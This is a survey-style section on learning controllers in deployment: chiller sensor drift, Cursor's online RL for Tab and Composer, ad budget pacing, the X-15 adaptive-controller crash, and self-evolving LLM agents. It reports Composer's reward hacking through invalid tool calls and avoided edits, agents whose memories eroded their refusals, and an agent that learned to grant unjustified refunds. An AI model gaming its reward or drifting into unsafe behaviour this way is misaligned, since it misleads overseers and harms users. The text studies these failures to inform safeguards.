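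Sensor faults create another risk for a controller that keeps learning. In one building, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit, which saved energy. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47°F. The networks might take a while to relearn, because a day of operation adds only about 300 examples, compared with about 10,000 from a month. The filter would use the same outdated predictions, so the old controller would be the main protection.

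### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains two models on its users' behaviour. The first, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Cursor wants to avoid distracting people with poor suggestions, so it builds that aim into the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

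0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is a penalty with a fixed weight, like a constant Lagrange multiplier. If the model overestimates that chance, nothing blocks the suggestion. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, but Jain doesn't publish the acceptance rate itself. A soft limit is reasonable here because an unwanted suggestion does little harm.

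Composer can do more damage, because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results show no significant decline. The post names one of these tests, Cursor's own CursorBench. It doesn't mention a test for harmful actions or a hard limit on what Composer may do, though Cursor may have safeguards that the post leaves out.

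In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These averages would hardly change if the model deleted someone's files once in a million sessions. Frequent updates make the release tests very important. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year, so if the tests missed a seriously worse version once in 1,000 releases, users would receive one or two such versions a year.

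Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its designers want. At first, the training software discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until staff noticed and changed the reward. The post omits how long this took and how many users it affected.

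In both cases, the model exploited the system's failure to record bad outcomes. The constraint methods in earlier sections have the same weakness, because a virtual queue can't rise after a violation that no sensor detects. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than a simulator does, because they complain when the model doesn't help them. This is plausible for a missing edit but much less so for a leaked password, which the user may never notice.

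### Controllers that adjust a price or a gain

Online advertising uses simpler learning controllers on a very large scale. An advertiser sets a budget, and software decides how much to bid in each of many rapid auctions. In one common approach, which Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur analysed in 2019, the software bids the value of each advertising slot divided by 1 + λ. If a slot is worth 2.00 and λ is 1, the bid is 1.00. The price λ responds to past spending much as the price from a virtual queue does. The software adjusts only λ, and it can do so after every auction.

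The constraint may be looser than an advertiser expects. Google has long allowed most campaigns to spend up to twice their average daily budget on a single day, as long as the monthly total stays within 30.4 times that budget. With a daily budget of 10, a campaign could spend 20 on each of 15 days and nothing on the others. It would spend 300 that month, within the limit of 304, but its hard violation of the daily budget would be 150. If charges go over Google's limits, Google credits the excess to the advertiser. This protects the advertiser's money even when the pacing software makes a mistake, but the rules don't include how often that happens.

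A refund cannot make up for a violation that destroys the equipment. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its Honeywell MH-96 flight controller continually adjusted its gains, which determine how strongly the control surfaces respond to an unwanted movement. The gain needs to be higher in the thin air at high altitude than in the thicker air lower down. The MH-96 estimated the right level by raising the gain until a small oscillation appeared and then reducing it.

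The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into a steep dive and began to pitch up and down. The MH-96, its adaptive controller, did not reduce the gain enough as the air thickened, and the growing oscillation broke the aircraft apart at an altitude of roughly 20 kilometres. The accident board attributed the initial loss of control to the heading error and the breakup to the oscillation caused by the MH-96.

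This aircraft had made 64 earlier flights with the adaptive controller. By the calculation in the previous section, 64 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.6% per flight. Those flights also provided little evidence about how the controller would behave after a spin at five times the speed of sound.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

Some language-model agents keep learning in deployment by rewriting their own files, even though their weights stay fixed. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it can connect to email and financial services, and it updates the files that hold its memory, identity and skills. It loads these files at the start of every session and can rewrite them whenever it learns something from an interaction, so there is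 no fixed update interval.

Laboratory studies suggest that this kind of learning can make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. The rate rose for every model on all three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

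A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. With a memory that kept updating, GPT-4o's rate was 51%, compared with 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. They attribute the effect to memories that describe how to complete tasks but not when to stop. In the terms of constrained decision processes, the agent was learning from rewards without a cost signal. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

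Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended change "misevolution" and found it in all four components they tested. A coding agent that summarised its past work refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first and 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

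| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the researchers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result came from a seemingly harmless step in which the optimised system generated three answers, then combined them or chose among them. This step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

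In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, their behaviour in the second task was unsafe 65.5% of the time. When agents considered adopting software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, even the best-performing model rejected only 7.3% of it. An instruction to check for danger beforehand raised that rate to 69%.

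The speed of the decline matters when testing an agent at intervals. When models retrained their own weights, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. But in a simulated customer-service job, a memory-based agent seemed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test queries at each check, though, so they could have missed a smaller, earlier decline.

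These studies don't measure how often deployed products cause harm. The researchers chose tasks likely to expose problems, and in one experiment they wrote misleading memories by hand. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the finding that ordinary experience can weaken refusals is fairly well supported, because two research groups found it with different agents and tests.

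Shao and colleagues tried to fix the memory and workflow problems by giving the model instructions, which reduced the problems but couldn't guarantee that the agent would comply. A check outside the agent, such as a daily cap on refunds in the payment system, would be more reliable, provided the agent couldn't change it. There is no equally simple check for malicious code.

A bad update may also be harder to undo in an agent's memory than in a model's weights. Cursor can replace a faulty version of Composer with an earlier one. But if the customer-service agent has turned its refund memory into a general rule and shared it with other agents, deleting the original memory leaves the rule and the copies in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these derived rules and copies, or on whether the unsafe behaviour returns once the agent starts learning again.
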